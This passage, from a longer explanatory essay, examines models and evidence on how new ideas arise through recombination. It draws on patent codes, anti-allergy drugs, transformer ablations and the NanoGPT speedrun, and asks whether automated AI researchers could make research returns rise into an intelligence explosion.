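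Innovators may also test a combination that isn't at the top of the list. One in a poorly explored part of the landscape might have little chance of success, but testing it could improve many later predictions. Such tests are most valuable to a company with several projects that can use the same data.

The later model treats tests more realistically, but it leaves out growth in the stock of ideas. It takes the set of possible designs as fixed, such as all the molecules that chemists could make from certain components. Agrawal and colleagues chose this approach in 2023 because they thought it described current uses of AI better than their model of combining ideas, which might suit AI with more human-like general intelligence. The model also reduces research to prediction and testing. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl divide research into more stages and find that AI's usefulness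 varies between them.

### Joining distant fields

So far, researchers have taken whichever combinations look best. But companies choose what to search for with profits in mind, and AI changes both the profits and the odds of success. When the Hubble Space Telescope sent back blurred images after its launch in 1990, scientists sharpened them with algorithms that doctors later adopted. Few people would have looked for medical tools in astronomy. *Bridging Distant Ideas* models how AI could affect a company's willingness to try combining such distant fields.

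In the model, a combination of two ideas at distance d succeeds with probability e^(−βd/P) and is worth d^η if it succeeds. P is the power of AI in research, β measures how quickly the odds worsen with distance, and η is between 0 and 1. More distant combinations are therefore worth more but are less likely to succeed. The expected value is highest at d = ηP/β, so doubling the power of AI doubles the distance companies aim for.

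Competition has the opposite effect. A successful company has a monopoly until a rival produces something better. AI makes research cheaper, which attracts more rivals and shortens the monopoly. A risky attempt to join distant fields then becomes less attractive than a safe improvement. Either effect could be stronger in principle, but in the paper's simulations more productive AI always leads to more distant combinations.

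In a simulation where the price of AI falls over time, so many companies enter that they aim for closer combinations, and knowledge grows more slowly than when the price rises in line with the stock of ideas. This result depends on companies doing research to win temporary monopolies, so it would apply less to universities and public laboratories, which have other reasons to take risks.

The paper predicts that full automation would reduce the target distance to zero, and knowledge would then stop growing. It argues that AI works best in fields with plenty of data and that companies using similar tools will pursue similar ideas. Both concerns are plausible, but the drop to zero follows from the formula for P, which is proportional to α^κ · (1 − α)^(1−κ), where α is the share of research tasks that AI performs and κ is the share at which its power peaks.

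If κ is 0.6, companies aim furthest when AI performs 60 percent of the tasks. At 20 percent, they aim for about 68 percent of that distance, and at 95 percent, for about 57 percent. At 100 percent, the distance is zero because the factor 1 − α is zero. The formula also gives zero when AI performs no tasks. Taken literally, this is wrong, because people joined distant fields before they had AI, as the Hubble algorithms show.

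So neither endpoint is credible, although novelty could still decline at high levels of automation. The paper proposes measuring the distance between ideas using patent citations or text similarity. Economists could then check whether companies that automate more of their research combine ideas from more closely related fields.

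## What patents, papers and AI research show

Researchers can also use patent records to test theories of how new ideas arise. If Weitzman and Charles Jones are right, most inventions should combine existing technologies, and inventors should not run out of untried combinations. Jones's model also predicts that the flow of valuable new ideas rises over time, whereas Kortum's predicts that it stays constant.

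To count combinations, researchers need a list of the things that can be combined. The US patent office has one because its examiners label every patent with codes for the technologies that make it new.

### Two counts of new combinations

Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, used these codes to study US patents from 1790 to 2010. There are about 161,000 codes in 474 classes. Over the whole period, 77 percent of patents had at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12 percent.

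Youn and colleagues find that about 60 percent of patents have a combination of technology codes that no earlier patent had, and that this share hardly changed in two centuries. New codes were as plentiful as new patents until about 1870 but have become much rarer since, so nearly all recent inventions combine technologies that already had codes.

The data probably exaggerate the shortage of new technologies. The number of codes had reached about 150,000 by the late nineteenth century, which leaves only about 11,000 for everything since, including antibiotics and computers. When examiners create a code, they also apply it to older patents that fit, so a technology can seem much older than it is.

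Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas (2013), whose results Jones cites, instead find that new combinations of existing technologies rose from 50 percent of US patents in the 1800s to more than 75 percent in recent decades.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a combination. Youn and colleagues include single codes, so a patent that introduces a technology on its own counts as new. A combination of existing technologies needs at least two codes, so when nearly half of patents had only one, the share of such combinations could hardly have been much above 50 percent.

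Averaging over time also affects the comparison. The US has granted more than half of all its patents since 1980. If the share with new combinations was 50 percent before then and 75 percent afterwards, the overall figure would be about 63 percent, close to the 60 percent that Youn and colleagues report. They fit a straight line to cumulative totals, which can hide a gradual rise in the share. The two studies' results therefore differ more in trend than in level, and by either measure most recent patents contain a new combination.

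Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas also find that more than 80 percent of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. This suggests that modern economies lose very few technologies, though we can't tell from patents how many crafts people forgot before 1790. The loss rate matters because, in the models where ideas can disappear, a small one was enough to stop an explosion.

### How many combinations are left

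Inventors have plenty of combinations left to try. The 161,000 codes make about 13 billion pairs, and the patent office granted 390,000 patents in 2019. If each had covered one new pair, inventors would need about 33,000 years at that rate to cover them all. There are about 50,000 times as many groups of three as there are pairs.

Inventors don't choose combinations at random. Youn and colleagues consider the time when there were 10,000 codes and 10,000 of roughly a million possible combinations were already in use. A random choice would have repeated an existing combination about 1 percent of the time, far below the actual 40 percent. (They square the 1 percent and get 1 in 10,000, but the conclusion is the same.) Many of the unused combinations are presumably worthless, such as the paper's exploding prosthetics and espresso-making toothbrushes.

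If good combinations of closely related technologies ran out, inventors would have to look further afield, and more patents would combine technology codes from different classes. This happened for a while. Before 1930, about half of all patents with several codes had them all in one class. That share fell to about 30 percent after the Second World War, but since about 1970 it has risen back to around 50 percent. Either plenty of close combinations remain, or the burden of knowledge has made inventors too specialized to attempt distant ones.

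Lee Fleming's 2001 study of patents, *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, found that unfamiliar combinations are less useful on average but vary more in usefulness, which allows for both failures and breakthroughs. According to Youn and colleagues, Uzzi and colleagues (2013) found that high-impact scientific papers combine atypical and conventional knowledge. A researcher who wants a breakthrough therefore has some reason to try unusual combinations, though each test is more likely to fail.

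### Recombination in drug research

Chemists can say exactly what is in a drug molecule, whereas patent codes describe technologies only roughly. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, treats a drug's functional groups as its ingredients. These clusters of atoms largely determine how the drug acts in the body. An algorithm found 1,044 functional groups in 13,786 anti-allergy drugs that 310 companies developed between 1990 and 2010.

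A drug counts as novel if it contains a functional group that no earlier anti-allergy drug had. It counts as a recombination if all its groups were known but the company had never used them together. Thirteen percent of the drugs were novel, 79 percent were recombinations, and the rest were refinements, which reuse a combination the company had used before. If a combination has to be new to the whole market, the share of recombinations falls to 65 percent.

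Teng asks whether recombination crowds out new ideas or sustains progress. Between 1990 and 2010, the share of novel drugs fell from 20 to 8 percent, while that of recombinations rose from 68 to 82 percent. Companies kept patenting roughly 650 drugs a year, so Teng concludes that recombinations made up for the decline in novelty.

The study's own counts make it doubtful that recombinations crowded out novel drugs. Companies patented an average of 697 drugs a year in 1990–95 but only 526 in 2006–10. Applying the shares for 1990 and 2010 to these averages gives roughly 140 novel drugs and 470 recombinations a year at the start, and 40 and 430 at the end. On this estimate, recombinations gained share only because novel drugs declined faster. Since recombinations also declined, they don't appear to have fully replaced the lost novel drugs.

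In the company data, a company that had used 1 percent more functional groups patented about 1.07 percent more drugs over the next five years, or 0.88 percent more after allowing for how many drugs it already had. This is close to the result of Agrawal and colleagues' search model when θ is zero, where discoveries rise in proportion to the ideas within reach. If θ were 0.1, the increase would be about 2 percent for the median company, which had used 23 functional groups, and more than 5 percent for a company that had used 77. The estimate shows no sign of explosive returns to knowledge, but it is a correlation, and companies with larger research budgets may both use more functional groups and patent more drugs.

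Teng uses stock-market reactions to patents to compare the value of novel drugs, recombinations and refinements. Among drugs that never entered clinical trials, the type made no clear difference. Among those that did, novel drugs were worth 183 percent more than refinements, and recombinations were worth 73 to 95 percent more. The margins of error are too wide to be sure that novel drugs were worth more than recombinations.

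Teng then fits a growth model to the data. Without recombination, growth in the model falls by 80 percent at first and eventually to zero. Subsidies for novelty raise growth only temporarily, while subsidies for recombination raise it permanently. These results support the view that recombination sustains progress, but they depend heavily on the assumption that new ingredients become rarer as more are discovered. They also come from one fairly simple class of drugs, and a functional group that is new to anti-allergy drugs may be an old one from another branch of medicine.

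### Do valuable ideas arrive faster?

In both Kortum's model and Jones's, a valuable idea is one that beats the best so far. If the number of attempts K grows by 3 percent a year in Kortum's model, researchers make 0.03K new attempts a year. Each has about a 1/K chance of beating the best so far, so researchers break the record for each product about 0.03 times a year, however large K becomes. In Jones's model, the number of records per ingredient stays constant, so the number of valuable ideas grows as the number of researchers grows.

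Kortum was trying to explain why US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Jones has more recent data and several other measures:

| Measure | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US patents to American inventors | 1985–2019 | Up from about 40,000 to 186,000 a year |
| US patents in 129 technology classes | 1950–1990 | Up in 121 of them, by 3.6 percent a year on average across all 129 |
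| Breakthrough patents | 1900–1980 | Up fourfold |
| Breakthrough patents | 1980–2002 | Up about eightfold |
| Academic publications | 1970–2020 | Up 3.3 to 4.4 percent a year, depending on the database |

Jones argues that if Kortum's model were right, the rise in patents would have made economic growth about eight times faster, which did not happen.

Patents from 1985 and 2019 may not be comparable, because patent law changed in the 1980s and companies may now patent smaller ideas. The "breakthrough" measure, from Kelly and colleagues (2021), is meant to address this. They used software to find patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Jones reasons that inventors would have patented such ideas under either the old or the new rules.

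This answers only part of the objection. The number of breakthrough patents was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980 and then rose sharply, just when the law changed. Computers explain some of the rise, but excluding computer and electronics patents, the number still grew by 2 percent a year from 1950 to 2002. The growth across technology classes began before the legal changes, but patents to American inventors were flat for most of that time, so foreign inventors must account for much of the increase. Some of them may simply have started filing in the United States. Publication counts have a similar weakness, because academics whose careers depend on publishing can split one result into several papers.

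The anti-allergy drugs don't show a rising flow at all, although most of them probably never beat the best existing treatment.

On balance, the evidence moderately favours Jones's model over a constant flow. It supports small improvements more strongly than combinations, because any process in which improvements get proportionally smaller needs more and more of them to keep growth steady, whether or not inventors find them by combining ideas.

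### More ideas, less growth from each

Teng notes that Bloom and colleagues (2020) found sharp declines in research productivity in semiconductors, agriculture and medicine. They measure productivity as growth per unit of research effort, so it can fall even when there are many possible combinations of ideas.

In Jones's model with an exponential tail, a new ingredient improves the best recipe by 1 percent when there are 100 ingredients but by only 0.125 percent when there are 800, even though the number of possible recipes rises from 10^30 to about 7 × 10^240. A researcher who evaluates one ingredient a year makes as many improvements at 800 ingredients as at 100 but contributes only an eighth as much growth.

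According to Teng, Fort and colleagues (2025) find a similar pattern in real companies, where each researcher now produces more patents but the same amount of patenting is associated with less growth than before. In Weitzman's model, a rise in the cost of tests would also lower research productivity, no matter how many pairs were still untested. The fall in productivity that Bloom and colleagues report is therefore compatible with a huge supply of combinations, and isn't evidence that they are running out.

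### Do gains in AI training multiply?

AI research allows a more direct test of how ideas combine, because researchers can change one component of a system, retrain it and measure the difference, usually as a saving in computing power. If one change halves the computing power needed to reach a given performance and another cuts it to a third, both together should cut it to a sixth, provided the gains multiply. If both changes remove the same waste, together they might cut it only to a third, and if they interfere with each other, the saving could be even smaller.

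In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this on small language models. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. They also reversed four later changes to the transformer, including one to how it tracks word order.

| Changes | Separate gains multiplied | Measured gain together | Same gain from single training runs |
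|---|---|---|---|
| Four changes to the transformer | 3.55× | 1.33× | 2.7× |
| All tested changes since the LSTM | 21.7× | 7.9× | 5.9× |

Multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain on either measure, but the size of the overstatement depends on the method. The combined gain from the four transformer changes is twice as large when measured from single training runs as from curves fitted across model sizes.

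The separate gains may overstate how much each improvement contributed, so we can't conclude from them that the improvements partly cancel. These gains were mostly measured by putting an old component into a modern model, which Gundlach and colleagues compare to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine may perform worse there than it did in the Model T, which would make the new engine look more important than it was.

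A made-up example shows why this points to cooperation between the parts. Suppose two changes together make training four times as efficient, but each alone makes it only 1.5 times as efficient. Removing either from the finished system then cuts efficiency from 4 to 1.5, a factor of 2.7. Multiplying the two factors gives 7.1, more than the true gain of 4. But testing each change separately on the old system would have predicted a gain of only 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. The combined gain therefore looks smaller than multiplication predicts when the changes are removed from the new system, and larger when they are added to the old one.

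This is an example of a rugged landscape, in which the value of one change depends on which others have been made. If the explanation is right, a researcher who tests changes one at a time on an old design will undervalue some of them.

### Gains that grow with scale

How much an improvement helps can also depend on how much computing power is used. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM in their smallest comparisons and 77 times as efficient at 2017 levels of computing power. At 2023 levels, an early version of the transformer would by itself account for a 352-fold gain. Developers also learned to balance model size against the amount of training data, a change known as the switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling. That multiplies the gain by 3.7, and all other improvements multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360.

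The transformer and the better balance of data account for 88 percent of this progress when it is measured in logarithms, so that equal percentage gains count equally. Most of the other improvements contributed less than a factor of 1.5 each. On this account, AI progress has depended much more on two large ideas than on an accumulation of small combinations.

The exact figures are uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate to the much larger systems of 2023. The total also depends on how much faster transformers improve with computing power than LSTMs do. Changing that difference by 25 percent can put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, and a less careful method gives a far wider range. The two large ideas still account for most of the progress in these tests.

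An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found little sign that new algorithms change how fast models improve with scale. It relied on published results, while Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled comparisons, which are better evidence for the algorithms they tested. It is less clear why researchers found algorithms that suit large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they may have done so because they expected to have ever more computing power, and that they might have looked for different algorithms if the amount had been fixed.

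### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides a complete list of successful improvements to one small system. Contestants train a language model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy on eight graphics processors, as fast as they can, and the code is public. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, four of them set with help from an AI agent. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

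The table combines that final time with those in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) and *TrainBridge* (2026).

| Records | Training time | Total speedup | Average time saved per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 45 to 10.8 minutes | 4.2× | 18 percent |
| 8 to 15 | 10.8 to 3.95 minutes | 2.7× | 13 percent |
| 15 to 39 | 237 to 147 seconds | 1.6× | 2.0 percent |
| 39 to 50 | 147 to 128 seconds | 1.1× | 1.3 percent |
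| 50 to 77 | 128 to 86 seconds | 1.5× | 1.5 percent |

Contestants set the first 20 records in about eight months and the other 57 in about fourteen. The later records came faster, but each saved less. This resembles Jones's picture of a growing number of small improvements, but the competition may also have attracted more people, and nobody recorded how many hours they worked.

Many records are straightforward recombinations of existing ideas. One adapted a pattern of connections from the U-net, another neural network design, to the transformer. Another combined a 2017 method for storing word data with ideas from the Chinese company DeepSeek. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contestants imported unchanged, 3.0 to techniques they adapted and 1.6 to ones they invented. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The easy imports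 came first and inventions became more common later, the reverse of the trend in anti-allergy drugs. An AI model helped classify the records, and the line between adapting and inventing is a matter of judgment.

The three factors had to multiply to roughly the total speedup, because each record's gain is measured against the previous record's time. Their product, about 32, doesn't show what each change would have done on its own.

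*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025, with one contributor's rough estimate of the seconds each saved. The estimates add up to 28 seconds, while the record fell by about 35. If each change had instead cut the time by a fixed percentage, the total would be 26 seconds. The changes are so small that adding and multiplying their effects give almost the same total, and the estimates are too rough to show which is right. But there is no sign that the gains cancelled each other out.

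Some of the changes would have been useless without earlier ones. In 2024 a contestant introduced Muon, a method for adjusting the model's parameters during training. Several of the 16 changes make Muon more accurate or faster, so they could save time only after Muon existed. As in Weitzman's model, new ideas made further ones possible.

The gains also depend on the hardware. *TrainBridge* reran the records on a different kind of AI chip. Record 48 was faster than record 47 on the original chips but slower on the new ones, where it took 574 seconds compared with 542. From record 39 to record 50, though, training time fell by 11 percent on the new chips, compared with 13 percent on the original ones.

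The gains from these records seem to depend less on model size than the gains from the transformer do. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, by one of the researchers behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reports that the combined speedrun improvements help a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost as much as the small one. When contestants turned to a medium-sized model, most of the progress came in a single step, from scaling up what had worked on the small one. However, some tricks probably work only at one size, and the competition's founder doesn't expect all of them to carry over.

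The speedrun's greatest weakness as evidence is that its records omit failed ideas. Contestants keep a change only if it works with everything already in the code, so the list doesn't show how many promising changes cancelled each other out. The contributor who listed the 16 changes advises people to expect about 20 bad ideas before a good one, and to test ideas quickly instead of trying to predict which will work.

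## Whether automated researchers would make returns rise

A speedrun contestant who tries twenty bad ideas for every good one can progress faster by testing faster. AI systems could write and run the tests for her, and some of the ideas they found would make AI systems better at writing and running tests. Because of this loop, some people expect research to accelerate once AI systems do it. Applied to Weitzman's account of research, their argument has six premises:

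1. Possible ideas are abundant.
2. The capacity to process them limits progress.
3. AI researchers can supply that capacity.
4. Their discoveries enlarge it further.
5. Successes do not become rarer fast enough to offset the extra capacity.
6. No other input to research runs short.

Premises 1 to 3 support only a single jump in the pace of research. Lasting acceleration also requires premises 4 and 5, and both must hold strongly enough for each round of research to yield proportionally more than the last. Premise 6 is mainly about experiments and the computing power they use, which is a separate subject.

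### A jump in capacity

Premise 1 can fail for AI software even though there are far more combinations of existing ideas than anyone could test. Better software can presumably improve the AI system that a given set of computers runs only up to some limit. As the software approaches that limit, further research achieves less, and r has to fall to zero. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, accept this but see no reason why the limit should lie just above the level at which AI systems can do all AI research. They argue that humans are only the first species on Earth able to do science, and that human research still benefits from a larger population and more specialization. They also expect developers to train such systems with far more computation than a human brain performs as a person grows up, which suggests that the systems could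 learn much more efficiently. A distant limit would leave room for a long acceleration, but it doesn't show that one will happen.

Premise 2 fails if researchers lack knowledge more than they lack time for tests. Agrawal and colleagues cite evidence that people often have to live near experts, know them personally or work in the right institution to learn what they know. They also cite an estimate that the number of scientific papers grows by 8 to 9 percent a year, doubling every eight or nine years. But AI can help researchers find knowledge as well as help with tests. BenchSci, for example, searches millions of papers for reports on which antibodies worked in experiments, so that scientists can choose better ones. Search tools help less with knowledge that people have never written down, such as a technician's feel for a delicate procedure. This is probably less of a problem for AI research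 than for laboratory science, because so much of AI research consists of code.

Eth and Davidson defend premise 3 with a rough calculation. Training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so the computers that trained the model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. The copies might think slowly at first. If each needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

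More copies don't help with tasks that none of them can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a lack of taste as an example, presumably meaning poor judgement about which ideas to test. If people still had to do a tenth of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research would be only ten times as fast, and extra copies would add nothing. Some steps also have to happen in order. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

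People could respond by spending all their time on the tasks that AI can't do, and the share of such tasks may shrink. If that share fell from a tenth to a hundredth, research could become ten times faster again. But each gain will be limited until AI can do every task, including choosing what to test.

### What each idea does to capacity

The main difficulty with premise 4 is that most discoveries don't increase the capacity to make more of them. A better anti-allergy drug doesn't help chemists test the next one, so automated drug research might produce many more drugs without creating a feedback loop. Even an improvement in AI may not help AI research. Making a model cheaper to run, for example, achieves little if the model can't do research. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have little effect on the world.

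But the loop requires only improvements that help with AI research, and developers can use more efficient training to build a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the loop could even speed up AI research without much effect on the rest of the economy, if the systems improved only at the narrow skills AI research requires.

The strength of the loop depends on how capacity changes as the stock of ideas grows. In the simplest case, the number of new ideas is the success rate q times the number of tests T:

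dA/dt = q · T

- If T is constant, researchers find the same number of ideas every year, and the stock grows linearly.
- If T is proportional to the stock, so that T = kA, the stock grows at the constant rate qk, which is exponential growth.
- If T rises faster than the stock, for instance with A^1.5, the growth rate itself rises, and growth accelerates.

Weitzman's limit is the middle case when research capacity keeps pace with the stock. He doesn't calculate r, but it follows from his limit, here in Tsur and Zemel's notation:

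1. When possible ideas are abundant, researchers find π'(0) · J new ideas per period, where J is the research budget and π'(0) is the chance of success that the first dollar buys.
2. Add up all the periods. The stock equals the starting stock plus π'(0) times cumulative research spending.
3. Once the starting stock is a small part of the total, doubling cumulative spending doubles the stock. That means r = 1 exactly.

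So in Weitzman's limit, if the capacity of automated researchers were proportional to the stock of ideas, growth would be steady, on the borderline between slowing down and accelerating. It could still be much faster than it is now.

Before the limit binds fully, r is slightly above 1. In the earlier numerical example, φ is 0.11 at a stock of 1,000 ideas, which makes r about 1.1. Growth accelerates at that point, but r then falls back towards 1, so the growth rate can rise by only another 11 percent before it levels off. An r above 1 therefore leads to an explosion only if it doesn't fall back towards 1 in this way.

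Although an r of exactly 1 may seem unlikely in practice, Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep progress near it by putting up obstacles when AI improves alarmingly fast and removing them when it slows, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

Whether capacity grows as fast as the stock, or faster, depends on how much each new idea adds to capacity. Imagine a laboratory that runs 1,000 tests a year, of which 1 percent succeed. Each success might leave its capacity unchanged, add ten tests a year, or raise capacity by 1 percent. The last two are the same at first, because 1 percent of 1,000 is ten. The table shows how many ideas the laboratory has found in each case.

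| Effect of each new idea on capacity | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Adds ten tests a year | 22 | 49 | 82 | 123 | 172 |
| Raises capacity by 1 percent | 22 | 51 | 91 | 160 | 533 |

Growth is exponential if each idea adds a fixed number of tests, but if each idea multiplies capacity by a fixed factor, growth becomes infinite in a finite time. In the last row, the laboratory is running about 200,000 tests a year by the end of year 10, and the formula gives an infinite number about 18 days later. For the first four years, though, the last two rows would be hard to tell apart by counting discoveries.

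Gains in AI training tend to multiply, at least roughly. This would make an explosion likely only if every idea brought the same percentage gain, but in the NanoGPT speedrun, later records saved a much smaller percentage than early ones.

In an intermediate case, the percentage gain from each idea shrinks as ideas accumulate. Suppose the Nth idea raises capacity by a fraction b/N, for some constant b. Capacity then grows in proportion to N^b, so it doubles b times whenever the number of ideas doubles. If the success rate is constant, the number of ideas doubles whenever cumulative research doubles, and r equals b. With b = 1, the 100th idea raises capacity by 1 percent and the 1,000th by 0.1 percent, so each idea adds the same number of tests. Growth accelerates under this rule only if b is greater than 1, which means that the 100th idea raises capacity by more than 1 percent.

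Estimating b from real data is hard because the result depends on how many earlier ideas are counted. Applying the rule to the first and last of the 77 speedrun records gives a b of about 0.8, which would mean slowing growth. But this counts the starting system as the first idea, when it already contained many. Counting it as the 51st gives a b of 3.8. Estimates of r can have the same problem, because r compares progress with cumulative research, including research done before the data begin.

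### How fast successes become rarer

If capacity only keeps pace with the stock of ideas, premise 5 has no room for error. Suppose the success rate falls by 10 percent each time the stock doubles. Then r drops from 1 to about 0.87, and each doubling of the stock takes 11 percent longer than the one before. Growth can accelerate despite rarer successes only if capacity grows faster than the stock. If capacity doubles three times for every two doublings of the stock, growth accelerates as long as the success rate falls by less than 29 percent each time the stock doubles.

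There are good reasons to expect successes to become rarer. Researchers usually take the easiest improvements first, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that the complexity of the search will eventually overwhelm any technology for finding good combinations. But in their account, the difficulty of making discoveries depends on what nature allows, how easily people can find it, and the path earlier research has taken. Although AI can't change what nature allows, it could make good combinations easier to find and steer research away from dead ends. The decline may also be uneven. In a passage they quote, Charles Jones allows that one discovery might set off a series of others, though he adds that research could equally well stagnate for a long time.

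In Jones's model of recipes, much depends on the quality of ideas that nobody has found yet. He doesn't consider automated researchers, so the following derivation extends his model. Suppose that the best recipe is a design for an AI researcher, and that doubling its productivity doubles the amount of research the same computers can do.

1. In Jones's model, the best productivity Z is roughly proportional to N^(1/β), where N is the number of ingredients evaluated and a larger β means a thinner tail.
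2. Researchers evaluate new ingredients at the rate dN/dt = α · R^λ · N^φ, where α is a constant.
3. If research effort R is proportional to Z, it is also proportional to N^(1/β). Then dN/dt is proportional to N^(λ/β + φ).
4. Growth accelerates if λ/β + φ is above 1. For φ below 1, this is the same as λ/(β(1 − φ)) > 1.

The expression in the last step is the returns parameter:

r = λ/(β(1 − φ))

Each time cumulative research doubles, the number of ingredients doubles λ/(1 − φ) times, and each time the number of ingredients doubles, the best productivity doubles 1/β times.

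A normal distribution behaves like β = 2, so with λ = 1 and φ = 0, r is 1/2. Productivity then rises by the same amount every year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. AI researchers would keep designing better AI researchers, but the percentage improvement would keep shrinking. For progress to accelerate with no duplication of work, past research would have to help a great deal, with φ above 0.5. With an exponential tail, λ = 1 and φ = 0, r is 1, the same borderline value as in Weitzman's limit.

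Other distributions have no fixed r. The table shows how many times the best productivity doubles when the number of ingredients doubles, calculated from the earlier figures. This number equals r when λ = 1 and φ = 0.

| Distribution of productivity | r from N = 100 to 200 | r from N = 400 to 800 | Growth if research effort follows productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | Exponential |
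| Normal | 0.5 | 0.5 | Linear |
| Lognormal | 7.2 | 14 | Explosive |
| Gompertz | 0.2 | 0.2 | Slower than linear |

So the same automated researchers could produce an explosion or barely improve, depending on the distribution.

All these values also depend on Jones's assumption that sorting recipes takes no effort. If every recipe needs its own test and the tail is exponential, doubling the number of tests from one million to two million raises the productivity of the best recipe found by about 5 percent, which is an r of about 0.07. So with thin tails, extra testing capacity alone can't keep research accelerating.

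### Faster research or higher returns

AI could make research much faster without changing r. Suppose research capacity rises tenfold once and then grows at its old rate. The stock's growth rate jumps and gradually returns to its old value, and the stock ends up 10^r times as large as it would otherwise have been. That is about 3 times as large if r is 0.5, 10 times if r is 1 and 100 times if r is 2.

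A one-time improvement has a more lasting effect if the loop is closed and r is exactly 1. The growth rate is then qk, so making each idea support ten times as many tests permanently raises the growth rate tenfold, but the rate doesn't rise any further after that.

Acceleration doesn't require r to rise either. If r is already above 1, automation can turn steady growth into accelerating growth just by letting research advances increase the amount of research being done.

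Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with a toy model in which an AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software becomes twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. In one version, the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, so the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. In the other, the second doubling takes 3 papers and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, so the first two take 2 and 1.5 months, and infinitely many fit into 8 months. Doublings slow down only if the number of papers each one needs grows faster than the number of researchers. The first version has an r of about 0.63 and the second about 1.7.

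Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Eth and Davidson guess that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, and that millions of automated researchers might initially shorten this to a month or two. If the first doubling then takes a month and r is 0.7, the next ones take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although progress would be slowing, software would still become about 30 times as efficient in under a year. They think this is perhaps as fast as AI capacity grows today, including the gains from more and better hardware. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 81 days, although r would presumably fall before then.

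Automated researchers might also change r itself. If they coordinated their work better than people do, they would duplicate less of it, which would raise λ. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 would double r. But copies of the same system might tend to have the same ideas, which would lower λ. Better access to past research could raise φ, as in the search model of Agrawal and colleagues. None of these changes would appear in data on human research, so even a perfect estimate of past r might be wrong for automated researchers.

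### Estimates for AI software

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Ho and Whitfill explain why both are hard to measure. Counting papers on language processing misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in transformers, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Counting staff and computers at AI companies misses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimates of r. For software progress, there are only average growth rates, so Ho and Whitfill have to assume that it has been steady, although reasoning models may have sped it up. They also doubt that a formula for economies where inputs grow by a few percent a year still works when inputs grow by orders of magnitude in a few years.

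Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson report a central estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4, and estimates for other kinds of software from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Allowing for improvements these figures miss, they put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if the amount of hardware is fixed. Ho and Whitfill get central estimates above 1 when they count papers, but their figures for OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025 imply an r just under 1. If computing power for experiments stopped growing, they would divide all their estimates by three, which puts them below 1. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that software now improves about tenfold a year (with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50), where earlier estimates of r assumed threefold. With research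 input unchanged, that would roughly double r. But it adds that much of this progress may come from larger training runs, which would lower r, and it leans against an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, calculates that acceleration requires each extra point on an index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Its rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9 percent, and it reports evidence that the figure is rising. The estimates aren't fully independent, since *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* says that both it and Eth and Davidson rely heavily on the same 2024 study.

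The range for computer vision includes 1, the value from Weitzman's limit, but not 0.5, the value from Jones's model with a normal tail. Ho and Whitfill suggest dividing by three when the supply of computing power for experiments is fixed. The range then runs from about 0.27 to 0.8, which includes 0.5 but not 1. The correction for experiments therefore matters more here than the choice between the two models.

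## Experiments and compute as the remaining limit

The correction for experiments matters so much because automated researchers can supply only part of the capacity to process ideas. They can propose combinations and write the code for a test, but running the test takes a laboratory, a hospital or many computer chips.

Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides research into four stages. Researchers choose a question, think of an idea for answering it, design a specific version and test it. For a new drug, that means choosing a protein to target, a way of acting on it and a molecule, and then running clinical trials. Oettl, who developed the framework with Agrawal and McHale, writes research productivity as a product:

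research productivity = question generation × idea generation × design generation × testing

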